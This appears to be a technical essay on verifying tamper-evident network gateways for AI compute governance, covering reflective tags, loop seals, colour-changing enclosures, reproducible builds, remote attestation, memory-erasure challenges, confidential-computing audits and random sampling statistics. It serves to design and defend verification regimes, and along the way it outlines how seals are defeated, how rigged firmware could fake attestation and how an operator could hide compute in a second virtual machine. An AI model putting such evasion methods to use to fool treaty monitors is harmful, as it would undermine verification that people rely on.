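Tolk found that experienced operators could reliably match instant photographs of a tag, but could not always tell whether one "constellation" had moved slightly. Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009) used a computer to make the comparison in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*.

The software finds thousands of small patches of similar brightness in each picture. It describes each patch with 128 numbers that stay nearly the same if the picture is rotated, enlarged or dimmed, and pairs up patches with similar descriptions. It then picks three pairs at random, calculates the shift, rotation and scaling that would line them up, and counts how many other pairs the same alignment matches to within one pixel. After many tries it keeps the alignment that matches the most pairs. The match score is the number of those pairs divided by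 the number of patches in the new picture.

The test used pictures of 244 tags. In 1,005 comparisons, both pictures showed the same tag under the same light. These comparisons scored 45% on average, and the lowest scored 3.28%. In nearly 1.2 million comparisons that should have failed, the highest score was 0.46%. Any threshold between 0.46% and 3.28% would have sorted every pair correctly.

The gap is narrower than the averages suggest. The true matches had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so a score of 3.28% is more than six standard deviations below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, a score that low would occur once in tens of billions of readings, but here one occurred in about a thousand readings. The low scores all came from pictures with focus problems, so the false-alarm rate of such a system depends on how often somebody takes a bad picture, which cannot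 be worked out from the average score.

The test also included no forgeries. The pictures that should not match showed either different tags or the same tag under a different light. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged that their software could not yet detect a change to a small area of a tag. They planned to look for such changes by subtracting one aligned picture from the other.

A year later, Merkle and colleagues ran 1,543 trials of a new reader on three tags. The reader completed 86% of the trials and recognised the tag in all of those. The software failed in the other 14%, usually because it could not read the printed label. At that rate, 140 out of 1,000 gateways would need another attempt. The researchers expected a barcode to be more reliable than printed characters.

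### Two thresholds and a thousand gateways

Any rule about mismatches will sometimes raise a false alarm and sometimes miss a real change. This hypothetical example uses a tag reader with the same scoring scale as Sandia's. Out of 1,000 readings of untouched tags, 979 score at least 10%, 20 are blurred and score between 1% and 10%, and one scores below 1%. Out of 100 readings of skilful forgeries, 90 score below 1%, eight score between 1% and 10%, and two score at least 10%.

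An inspector using a single threshold has to accept either more false alarms or more missed forgeries. The inspector can instead use two thresholds, passing any tag that scores at least 10%, rejecting any that scores below 1%, and photographing the rest again. A tag photographed again fails if its second score is also below 10%. If the two readings are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.001 + 0.020 × 0.021 = 0.00142, and the chance of missing a forgery is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0216.

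| Rule | False alarms per 1,000 untouched gateways | Forgeries missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail below 10% | 21 | 2 |
| Fail below 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Two thresholds, one repeat | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The second rule raises few false alarms but misses many forgeries. The third nearly matches the better single threshold in each column but needs about 20 extra pictures per round.

Even so, a round of checks on 1,000 gateways belonging to an honest operator would have a 76% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − (1 − 0.00142)^1,000). Monthly rounds would produce about 17 false alarms a year. The single 10% threshold would produce about 250 a year, or 21 a round, so the alarm from one replaced gateway would be hard to distinguish from the false ones. The parties therefore need to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches before the checks begin.

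Taking a second picture of a tag helps only if the first picture was bad, not if the tag has deteriorated. Tags in use will collect some harmless damage, so Merkle and colleagues wanted software that could distinguish a scratch or dent on an intact tag from a cut or a missing piece.

### Seals and who keeps them

A tag placed across a seam can work as a seal, but many seals are loops. The inspector threads a wire through the parts that must stay closed and locks its ends inside a small body. Wagman, in *Small device, big effect*, describes the metal version that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used since the 1960s, a copper and brass cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces. To check it, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. The agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals in 2021, including seals on its own cameras and other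 equipment.

Its replacement, which was in pilot use in 2022, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. The inspector takes three reference photographs when attaching it and compares them with new ones on a later visit, without removing the seal. For a gateway, the main advantage is that the inspector learns of a broken seal while still at the device, whereas a laboratory examining the metal cap might find the problem only after the inspector has left the country.

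The value of a seal also depends on who has had custody of it. Geelhood and colleagues reported that American laboratories had duplicated seals and had designed seals that could be opened and closed again without leaving a trace. They concluded that every known seal can be defeated. Defeating one becomes much harder if the verifier makes the seals, guards them before use and takes them away afterwards to examine in private. They considered seals supplied by the host state almost worthless against cheating by that state, because it could easily obtain identical replacements.

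They also wanted the operator to be able to attach its own seals to protect against its own insiders. Seals from both sides would help with the problem of who last had private access to a gateway, because the auditor could check whether the operator had opened it and the operator could check whether the auditor's engineers had.

Tolk argued that randomly removing some seals for laboratory analysis would greatly simplify field inspections and deter most adversaries, because a forger could not know which forgeries would be examined under a good microscope.

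### Housings that change colour

A clear housing lets an inspector see an added wire or a missing module without opening anything, but it is less useful for detecting a small, carefully filled hole. *Visually Obvious Tamper-Indicating Enclosure based on 02-Sensitivity* (Smartt, Corbin and Livesay, 2020) describes how IAEA inspectors search the surfaces of anodised aluminium cases for signs of entry, which is slow and subjective. Instruments such as eddy-current probes can help, but they work only on some materials, and a facility may not allow them.

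Sandia Lab News (2024) reported that the IAEA was concerned about adversaries who repair or counterfeit its seals. Sandia responded with a material that "bruises". In an oxygen-free atmosphere, engineers mix a solution of L-DOPA, a colourless chemical, into silicone and seal the silicone inside clear epoxy. If somebody drills through the epoxy, air spreads through the silicone and turns the L-DOPA into a dark brown pigment, discolouring the whole layer within about a day. The reaction is irreversible, so the stain remains even if the hole is filled.

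*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a transparent seal, 30 millimetres across, that uses the same chemistry. It contains chopped beads in several colours that have absorbed the solution. The random arrangement of the pieces identifies the seal, and a change to black shows that air has entered. Pulling hard on the wire makes a weak part inside collapse, which lets in air.

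Of 83 seals that the researchers assembled for testing, one turned black without any tampering and four more turned black when the wire was inserted. At that 6% failure rate, an inspector fitting seals to 1,000 gateways would lose about 60. Failures at this stage are only a nuisance, because the inspector is there and can use another seal.

Ageing is a more serious problem. After three or four months at room temperature, some seals were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. Heat, ultraviolet light and radiation sped up the darkening. The researchers made another 85 seals in 17 variations and traced the fault to the soft plugs through which the wire passes. Seals without plugs still looked fresh after more than four months, but they cannot hold a wire. A gateway may not need a wire, because a solid pad of the same material could be glued across the lid's seam. Somebody would have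 to test whether the glue let in air.

### Enclosures that measure themselves

Sensors can detect an intrusion while it is happening. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) describes a once common design, now discontinued, in which a mesh of fine conducting tracks surrounds the protected circuit. Anyone who pierces the mesh will very probably break a track. Such a mesh needs a battery because it has to detect intrusions even when the device is off.

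A physical unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery. It is an object whose tiny, random manufacturing variations produce a measurable response that even its maker cannot reproduce in a second object. *Ensuring physical security of multiple-chip embedded systems on a PCB* describes a PUF made as a flexible cover with a mesh of electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks for broken or shorted tracks. It then measures the capacitances between the electrodes and derives from them the cryptographic key that the device needs to decrypt its sensitive data. If somebody damaged the cover while the power was off, the measurements should give the wrong key. The work included statistics from 115 covers.

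The capacitances also drift with temperature and electrical noise, so the circuit uses error correction to produce the same key whenever the cover is undamaged. The same correction can also repair the effect of a small drill hole, which would then go undetected. Designers have to correct errors from temperature and noise without also correcting those from tampering.

A PUF cover also requires the auditor to trust electronics, unlike a pad that turns black, which has no circuit or key. The auditor has to believe that the circuit under the cover derives the key from the mesh, and that nobody copied the key during setup.

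Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, protected a whole server with two antennas inside its metal case. One antenna transmits at many frequencies and the other measures how strongly each arrives after bouncing around the interior. A new object in the case changes the reflections. For each frequency, the monitor compares the present strength *b* with the reference strength *a*:

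d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

*d* is 0 if *a* and *b* are equal, and 0.2 if *b* is half of *a*. The monitor averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Before the test, the researchers measured the untouched server 300 times under varying workloads and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

For ten days, a robot repeatedly lowered a needle one millimetre thick through holes in the lid of a running server. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions without a false alarm. With radio chips costing less than five dollars each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

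These are good results for a running machine, but the researchers chose the threshold so that none of the harmless measurements would exceed it. The lack of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the next ten days would also be free of them. The researchers also tested only the part of the case that the antennas covered well, and they had drilled the holes beforehand.

Continuous monitoring needs a very low false-alarm rate. The laboratory instrument took a quarter of a second per measurement, and each comparison used the average of ten measurements. A thousand gateways working at that pace would make about 35 million comparisons a day, so one false alarm per million would mean about 35 a day. If each alarm made a gateway erase its keys, the system would be unusable.

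Fans make radio tamper detection less reliable. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) tested a desktop computer with a thinner needle and a much narrower band of frequencies. With the threshold set while the fan was off, the system missed 24% of the needle insertions. When they turned the fan on, 83% of the harmless measurements set off the alarm. Once they raised the threshold enough to stop the false alarms, the system missed 77% of the insertions.

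A panel of 64 small reflectors, which the monitor could adjust electronically, solved much of this problem. The researchers searched for a setting in which the fan had little effect on the signal. With the fan running and the threshold unchanged, false alarms fell to 2.4% and missed insertions to 20%. Despite this large improvement, a treaty partner would still find that miss rate hard to accept.

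The operator may have a more basic objection to this method, which puts a radio transmitter inside the gateway. VNIITF's designers refused to include one in their trusted processor.

### Marks for an inspector with ten minutes

An inspector may have only a few minutes in a data centre's aisle, and the operator may not allow cameras or instruments near customers' machines. Marks that show the agreed configuration are most useful in these conditions. The gateway's designer could give each cable the same number and colour as its socket, so that a misplaced cable stands out. A stripe of paint across each screw head and the metal beside it would no longer line up if somebody turned the screw. A clear cover could have moulded recesses that fit over the switches only when they are in the agreed positions. A printed photograph of the correct layout could hang next to the device.

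These marks reveal mistakes and careless changes, and they leave the inspector more time for the seals. They would not stop a determined state, because anyone with the right paint can restore such a stripe. They would also help the operator's technicians notice and report a wrongly connected cable before an inspector mistakes it for cheating. For stronger protection, the inspector can pass a seal's wire through the connectors' latches, so nobody can move a cable without breaking the seal.

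Simple materials can sometimes replace a seal. At the Mayak plutonium store, the floor had to stay perfectly flat, and no standard IAEA seal fitted the covers of the storage shafts. Geelhood and colleagues suggested putting gravel or beads in the hole where the crane grips each cover. The crane could not lift the cover unless the gravel or beads were removed or disturbed, and an inspector could check for this by comparing earlier and later photographs.

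### Bad starts and practice copies

A seal preserves whatever was in the device when the inspector applied it, including any hidden fault. Geelhood and colleagues therefore told installation inspectors to examine and document every enclosure for trapdoors before sealing it. They also wanted temporary seals on unfinished work at the end of each day, so that nobody could modify it overnight. A seal on the case cannot reveal a change that arrives through a network cable, so inspectors also need to check firmware hashes.

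A state that wants to defeat a seal can practise in private on copies it buys or builds, damaging as many as it likes, and touch the real seal only when its method works reliably. White and colleagues noted that the IAEA's metal cap had been in use for over 45 years, and that the longer a design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any weakness it finds. They recommend replacing individual seals periodically, but designs also have to change.

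Practice is less useful against tags with random patterns, because a copy of one tag does not match the next. An adversary can still learn through practice to remove a tag intact. Merkle and colleagues were investigating extra features in the tag that an adversary would not notice and so would not copy. Keeping these features secret conflicts with the prover's demand for full documentation, although an operator might accept an undisclosed ingredient in resin on the outside of a box more readily than an undisclosed circuit inside it.

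Shaygan Tabar and colleagues assume that an attacker can build an exact replica of the protected computer. They defend against this by changing the reflectors' setting and keeping it secret, so that the replica does not show how the real machine will respond. In a data centre, the auditor would have to keep the setting secret inside a device that the operator had been allowed to inspect.

### Cameras, sensors and guards

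Harack and colleagues observe that all verification tools are imperfect and often have to be combined. If a seal and a camera each miss one intrusion in ten, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same intrusion only once in a hundred. But a single power cut or dishonest technician could defeat both. Geelhood and colleagues therefore required two layers of coverage with no common way to fail.

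A second layer also saves work. Nuclear stores seldom rely on one monitoring system, because its failure could force inspectors to measure every item again. An auditor who relied only on seals would face a similar task if a batch of 1,000 seals aged badly. With continuous video of the gateways, the auditor could check which of those with doubtful seals someone had approached, and dismantle only those.

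Geelhood and colleagues recommended placing each camera in the view of another, so that nobody can approach one unseen. Each camera should take pictures at random intervals, because an intruder who could predict the intervals could work between pictures. It should also hold recent pictures in its own memory, so that when a sensor detects movement the record includes the preceding minute. They suggested taking at least one picture every half hour when nothing is happening and one or more a second when somebody is moving.

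The cameras are also equipment in the prover's building, so inspectors have to seal and authenticate them too. They can test a camera without instruments by having one inspector walk through the room while another watches the nearly live picture, which shows that the signal comes from that camera at that moment. The operator will want to limit what the cameras can see, but this should be easier than in a weapons store, because a view of a closed gateway reveals nothing about customers' data.

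Radio waves could monitor a whole room. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* describes a system for confirming from a distance that valuable items remain in storage. It measures how radio waves travel through the room as a set of mirrors moves, and it can detect changes of a few millimetres. It does not need tamper-resistant sensors at the site, so the inspector has one less device to trust. The researchers tested it in a mock storage facility. Their experiments with a single fan suggest that it would be harder to use in a data hall with fans and technicians, but a locked room that held only the gateways might be still enough.

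Guards are expensive, but a guard from each side at the door of the gateway room could stop an intruder. A seal only records an intrusion, which the inspector may discover months later, after an undeclared model has left the building. Guards can be bribed or deceived, so seals and cameras remain useful as a check on them.

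## Showing what software and data a device holds

A gateway with intact seals and genuine chips could still be running the wrong program. To rule this out, the auditor needs a precise description of the program both sides approved and a way to find out what is in the device now. Software engineers have largely solved the first problem, but the second is harder because the usual methods rely on the device's own report.

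### From source code to a reference measurement

The auditor and the operator agree on source code that both have read. Each then compiles it on its own computers and hashes the result. If the hashes match, that hash becomes the reference measurement, and the approved firmware should give the same hash on any device.

This requires a reproducible build. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the open-source security group OpenSSF, defines this as a build from which anyone with the same source code can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. Ordinary builds often fail to produce identical copies, for trivial reasons. The compiler may write the date or a folder name into the program, or pack files in whatever order the disk lists them. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) describes these causes as well understood and notes that developers have tools to remove them.

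*They don't care about this* (2026) also describes a weaker standard, semantic reproducibility, which requires two programs to behave identically but allows their bytes to differ. This standard is little use to an inspector who compares hashes, because different bytes produce different hashes.

If a build cannot be made reproducible, a trusted builder can sign a statement of what it compiled. *Kettle* (2026) proposes attested builds partly because many production builds are not deterministic. Two rivals would then have to agree on a builder they both trust, and they were trying to avoid that kind of dependence on trust.

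Matching builds also do not rule out a rigged compiler. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) points out that if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, a program can be both malicious and reproducible. The parties can test a compiler by compiling its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the first compiler has not been tampered with and its build is reproducible, the final output should match it exactly. The test is harder for an FPGA, because the software that turns the circuit description into a configuration usually comes from the chip's maker without source code.

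The reference measurement must also cover settings. Suppose the gateway's firmware skips the traffic of any address listed in a file that nobody hashes. The operator could add an address to that file without changing the firmware's hash. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that an outside security audit of WhatsApp's private AI system treated such gaps as a major source of vulnerabilities.

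### Secure boot and remote attestation

When a typical computer starts, the processor runs a small program that the manufacturer wrote into the chip's read-only memory. This program loads the firmware, which loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system, which starts the application. Under secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next stage and does not run it if the signature is invalid.

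Many devices also keep a record of what they loaded. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and a register in the chip combines the hashes:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(next stage))

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads late cannot erase the record of how it was loaded. A change to any stage gives a different final value.

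For remote attestation, the auditor sends the gateway a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs the nonce and the register's value with its private key. The auditor checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to the vendor, and compares the value with the reference measurement. The nonce prevents the operator from replaying an old report.

Even an honest report describes only what the device loaded. As Gloria Z notes, a compromised operating system could replace programs after startup.

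### Where trust in the vendor returns

The vendor normally creates the private key or certifies it. Anyone who has the key, or can certify another one, can produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. A government that controlled the vendor could therefore run altered firmware on the gateway while an ordinary laptop signed valid reports that the firmware was unaltered. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

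The vendor usually signs updates too. Secure boot will accept a malicious update if the signature is valid. The recorded hash should then differ from the reference measurement, but only if the code that calculates the hash does so correctly and reports the true result.

Measurement begins with the first-stage code in read-only memory. The operator cannot rewrite this code, but the vendor cannot repair it either. Baker and colleagues cite flaws in Apple's first-stage code that no software update could fix. No earlier stage measures the first-stage code, so every later measurement depends on code that the auditor has to accept or inspect physically.

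### Why firmware cannot vouch for itself

The simplest rigged firmware would store the approved program's 32-byte hash and return it on request. To prevent this, the auditor could demand a hash of the whole program combined with a fresh nonce. The rigged firmware could then keep a compressed copy of the approved program and compute the hash from that.

More elaborate queries have the same weakness, because the suspect firmware controls the responses. Baker and colleagues compare this to a compiler that hides its own malicious code, but they still expect firmware attestation to catch less sophisticated tampering. For stronger assurance, they suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first-stage code.

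### Checks that depend less on the vendor

The gateway's designer can put the firmware on a separate read-only memory chip in a socket. The auditor switches the gateway off, removes the chip while the operator watches, and reads it with a reader the auditor brought. The operator can also read the chip with its own reader. The firmware is not running during the read, so it cannot falsify the result.

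A rigged memory chip could still detect an unfamiliar reader and return a clean copy. To avoid this, the parties could write the approved program to a new chip from a supply both have checked, install it together, and let the auditor take the old one away. The old chip should contain no customer data, because the gateway cannot write to it. Replacing the chip establishes what is on the new one, but the processor could contain other code and run that instead.

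A circuit with fixed logic and no firmware has no startup chain or updates. The auditor only has to check that the chip matches its design, though this is still difficult.

If part of the approved software is secret, the auditor cannot simply rebuild it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the reference measurement together by emulating a compliant startup inside a system that keeps the prover's code confidential. They caution that such a system is only as secure as the hardware and software it runs on, so using the same vendor's chip for this step would be circular. The gateway's code can be public, which avoids the problem.

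Updates need a different arrangement. Baker and colleagues think the authority to approve software could move from the vendor to the auditor if the vendor's key is revoked. But an auditor with sole authority could install firmware that copies customers' conversations. A safer design would store a public key from each of them in the startup code and require both signatures, although either party could then delay an urgent repair. The gateway would also need a counter to reject old versions, because a version with a known flaw would still carry two valid signatures.

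### Filling the memory with random data

Rigged firmware has to store its hidden program, or a clean copy of the approved program, somewhere. A memory challenge is meant to leave no room for either.

Suppose the gateway has exactly 256 megabytes of memory, one of which holds a hidden program. The auditor sends 256 megabytes of random data for the gateway to store. Random data cannot be compressed, so the gateway must either overwrite the hidden program or leave out a megabyte of the data. The auditor then requests the contents of randomly chosen positions and rejects any answer that is wrong or late. If a share *f* of the data is missing, the chance that none of *k* requests falls in the missing part is (1 − *f*)^*k*.

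Here *f* is 1/256, so 1,765 requests reduce the chance of missing the gap to one in a thousand. At ten microseconds per request, this takes about 18 milliseconds. Detecting a hidden four-kilobyte program with the same reliability would take about 453,000 requests, or 4.5 seconds.

The gateway also needs a small program to receive the data and answer the requests. If it needs two kilobytes and the auditor allows four, the other two can hold hidden software or data.

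Researchers developed these methods mainly to remove malware from cheap devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven protocols on three small commercial processors. The protocols were practical, although they could take several seconds on slow devices, and none was best in every setting. In the earliest, from 2010, the device returns a single keyed hash of all the random data instead of the data at separate positions. The last bits to arrive serve as the key, so the device cannot start computing the hash until it has received everything.

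Their paper also gives an example for newer protocols with a proven limit on cheating. For a device with 8 kilobytes of memory, 71 timed rounds establish that 90% of the memory has been overwritten, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of successful cheating. The simple formula above gives 66 rounds. The remaining 10% is about 800 bytes, which is more than enough for a secret trigger.

All of this assumes the auditor knows the gateway's true memory capacity. If the gateway has 257 megabytes, the hidden program survives. The auditor has to count every memory chip, including those in the optical transceivers, and needs physical evidence that no chip has more memory than documented. Huang's infrared pictures could rule out several extra kilobytes on a suitable chip, but perhaps not a few dozen bytes.

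The other assumption is that the gateway cannot store the surplus elsewhere and fetch it when needed. Most early protocols required the device to be isolated, for instance inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaced this requirement with a time limit on each answer. Light in a fibre takes about ten microseconds to travel one kilometre and back, so help from that distance would be noticeable, but a helper in the next rack would add far less delay. Unplugging the gateway's cables first is more reliable.

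Bursuc and colleagues also designed protocols in which the auditor sends only a short seed and the device calculates from it the data that fills its memory. This avoids a long transmission, but the auditor must be confident that a cheating device cannot recalculate missing pieces before the time limit, and a hidden fast processor would undermine that confidence.

A wipe could also help the operator, who is reluctant to release a used gateway that may contain customers' data. However, Gil-Pons and colleagues distinguish these protocols from permanent erasure, which must withstand laboratory attempts to recover the data. A cautious operator would probably keep or destroy the memory chips and release only the rest of the gateway.

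### Timing a device's access to its own memory

A similar method can check approved software without replacing it with random data. Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, restore a small computer to a saved state and make it calculate

H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) xⁱ mod p

Here vᵢ is each word in memory, sᵢ is a mask derived from random numbers, ⊕ combines the two bit by bit, x is a random number and p is a prime. Malware that has displaced part of the approved software must fetch the missing words from slower memory to get the right answer. This adds a little delay to each scan of the memory, so the researchers used 500 scans to make the total delay stand out from ordinary timing variations.

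The prototype checked 192 kilobytes in about ten seconds and detected malware consisting of a single instruction, with almost no misses and few false alarms. That is impressive for unmodified hardware, but the method depends on hidden data being slower to reach, so a rigged chip with extra fast memory would escape detection.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI chips in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They place random data in the chip's fast memory and later send a challenge that requires many unpredictable reads from it. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for an undeclared job, the data must travel over a slower link. On an Nvidia H100, moving ten gigabytes takes about 3 milliseconds from the chip's own memory and about 160 over the link. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of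 use, not as proof against every adversary.

Another proposed method fingerprints a chip by tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic. The fingerprint identifies the chip's model but not the individual unit, so a nearby chip of the same model could answer in its place.

### Showing that nobody has swapped the device

The auditor can recognise an individual gateway between inspections by giving it a secret key and sending it nonces (random numbers used once) at unpredictable times. The gateway signs each nonce together with its current measurement. A substitute without the key cannot produce a valid signature, so it fails at the next request.

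The schedule of requests determines whether the operator could briefly remove the gateway and put it back without being detected. Monfared and colleagues chose each waiting time between requests at random, from zero to 120 seconds. A gateway removed for more than two minutes would always miss a request, but a 30-second removal would go unnoticed about 56% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest another check that could cover short gaps. The verifier sends the device a password at startup, and the device keeps it only in memory that needs power, so unplugging the device erases the password.

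The parties could create the key together during installation, so the vendor would not need to certify it. They would still have to trust the chip's random-number generator, because a vendor that rigged it could predict the key. A physical unclonable function could tie the key to one object, but the circuit that reads the function would need inspection too.

A correct response shows only that something with access to the key answered. The operator could move the key-holding chip into another device or route traffic around the gateway, so the auditor still needs cameras and seals.

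The operator also faces a risk, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, and a rigged gateway could leak data through which one it chooses. A scheme with only one valid signature per message prevents this kind of leak. Baker and colleagues also point out that frequent requests may be incompatible with keeping a device disconnected from outside networks.

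### Confidential computing in AI audits

Confidential computing combines remote attestation with an enclave, a protected area whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. In 2024, OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried it for AI evaluation, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. Two years later, an outside auditor used it on a company's proprietary model.

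Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private safety prompts. The evaluators wanted to keep the prompts from Google, which did not want to hand over the model. The prompts and the model both went into an enclave on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud. In the general procedure, each side checks the signed report, uploads its secrets through an encrypted connection and approves the code before it runs. The evaluators then receive the results. Trask and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

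The audit still required trust in vendors in several ways. Intel's lowest-level firmware is closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild it. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. The auditing institute, AVERI, knew and accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code for running the model. Google, which owned the model and operated the cloud, also used its own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

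Trask and colleagues argue that closed processor firmware is less worrying because it is identical for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim. This is a fair argument about a dishonest cloud company, but it is weaker against a government that can direct the chipmaker, since the shared firmware could contain a trigger that only that government knows.

The operator's physical access is a further problem. Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have broken Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost and that Nvidia does not promise it will resist advanced physical attacks. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware.

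An attested enclave also does not account for everything else on a machine. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run a second virtual machine beside the approved one, and neither would have information about the other. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, diverting 1% of capacity would provide 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in one proposed AI treaty, in under four months. Every report from the approved virtual machines could still be valid.

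## Choosing units at random and running the inspection

The surest way to learn what is inside a gateway is to take it apart in a good laboratory. But this usually ruins the gateway, and the operator will not release one that has handled customers' data. The parties can avoid both problems by ordering more identical units than they need, choosing some at random for the auditor to dismantle, and putting others into service. Anyone who rigs a unit then risks having it sent to the auditor's laboratory.

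Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, called random selection "perhaps the most powerful" authentication tool. Random selection also offers a way to settle who handles the equipment last. In the procedure that MacArthur and colleagues proposed in 2012, the host first certifies several copies in private, and the inspecting party then chooses which copy to use and which to take home. The host is the last to examine the working copy alone, and the inspectors can do whatever they like to the copy they take home.

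MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues argue in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that random selection only moves the examination to a better time and place, and complain that people often treat it as a panacea. The auditor must still be able to recognise an altered chip, and must know that the units in service have not changed since the draw.

### A draw that neither side controls

In the nuclear proposals, the inspecting party picks the units it wants. That is safe for a host that has thoroughly examined every unit, but Baker and colleagues expect the operator to scan all the devices and tear down only a random sample. A vendor friendly to the auditor could have told it which of the remaining units contains a hidden transmitter, and the auditor could choose that unit for the busiest link. The operator can't choose freely either, because it could send the auditor only clean units.

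A coin-flip protocol gives the auditor and the operator a random result that neither controls. Cankaya and colleagues use one to generate random values for packet headers, and it would work equally well for choosing which units to inspect. The two sides agree on a numbered list of units. Each then picks a long random number in secret and gives the other its hash, so that neither can change its number later. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes, and combine them bit by bit. The combined bit is 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. The result is random if at least one side picked its number at random.

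Each side then feeds the result into the same published shuffling program on its own computer and gets the same order of units. The first 50 units might go to the auditor's laboratory and the next few to the operator's.

Whoever reveals second already knows the outcome and could refuse to continue if they dislike it. The rules should therefore treat a refusal as a failed inspection and not allow a second draw. All the units also need to be in joint custody before the draw, because a party that could swap units afterwards would not need to rig the draw.

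### How many units to examine

Suppose *K* of *N* units are altered and the auditor examines *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no altered unit. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula.

An auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 units finds a single altered unit with probability 50/1,000, or 5%. If ten units are altered, the chance of missing all of them is 950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991, or about 60%, so the auditor finds at least one with probability of about 40%.

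| Altered units out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one if the auditor examines 50 | Units to examine for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 50 | 93% | 57 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered units, the auditor would have to dismantle about a quarter of the order. These figures also assume that the laboratory recognises every altered unit it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the 40% chance of detection falls to about 22%.

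If an operator had to alter 1% of its devices to hide a training run, examining about 300 devices chosen at random would expose the tampering with 95% probability, whether the operator had 10,000 devices or 100,000. If altering a single device would be enough, Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to guard against the tampering by inspecting finished hardware.

The number of links also matters. Suppose a small data centre has one outside link, and the parties draw one gateway for it and three for the laboratory from a batch of ten. An operator that rigs two units has a 13% chance that one goes into service while the other escapes examination. Rigging any other number gives it no better chance, and rigging two carries a 53% risk that the laboratory finds at least one. In a data centre with 1,000 links, the operator can rig a single unit, see where it ends up and send the secret traffic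 through that link. Sampling would therefore be more effective with fewer gateways, or if the inspectors also checked every unit quickly, for example with infrared imaging, in addition to dismantling a few.

Larger samples cost less if the parties draw modules instead of whole systems. MacArthur and colleagues describe a neutron detector made of six separate polyethylene slabs, which are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship than a complete detector. They thought small size had become more important than simplicity, because inspectors with unlimited time in their own laboratory can cope with a complicated module. But very small modules are easy to lose track of. In the gateway, the hash processor could sit on a plug-in card, so that the auditor could dismantle 258 cards instead of 258 gateways.

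### One gateway from design to disposal

A chain of custody is a record of who held an item at each moment and what kept everyone else away from it. The table follows gateway 417, which the draw assigns to service.

| Stage | Who has custody | What the auditor sees | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Each side keeps its own copy of the files | All drawings and source code | The same |
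| Joint build or purchase | The factory, with observers from both sides | Parts, assembly and test results | The same |
| Operator's certification | The operator alone | Nothing | Everything, including its own private tests |
| Selection | Both sides together | Serial numbers, closed cases and the draw | The same |
| Installation | Both sides together, in the operator's building | Wiring, firmware hash, test results and seals | The same |
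| Routine use | The operator, under the auditor's seals and cameras | Hashes, seals and camera pictures | The traffic, a copy of the hashes and a closed case |
| Repair | Both sides together | The faulty unit's case and the choice of a replacement | The same |
| Disposal | Both sides together | Removal or destruction of the parts that held data | The same |

At the design review, the parties also need to agree on how much assurance they want. Kouzes and Fuller describe five levels, from 0 (no authentication) to 4 (the most that is economically possible). For monitoring equipment, they prefer level 3, which requires a rigorous development process, tracking of security flaws and independent repetition of some of the developer's tests.

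Joint building has little precedent. MacArthur and colleagues wrote that the project behind AVNG, the Russian information barrier, partially demonstrated it and explored some of the issues, but was not true joint development. If the parties buy the gateways instead, their observers can take components from the production line for testing.

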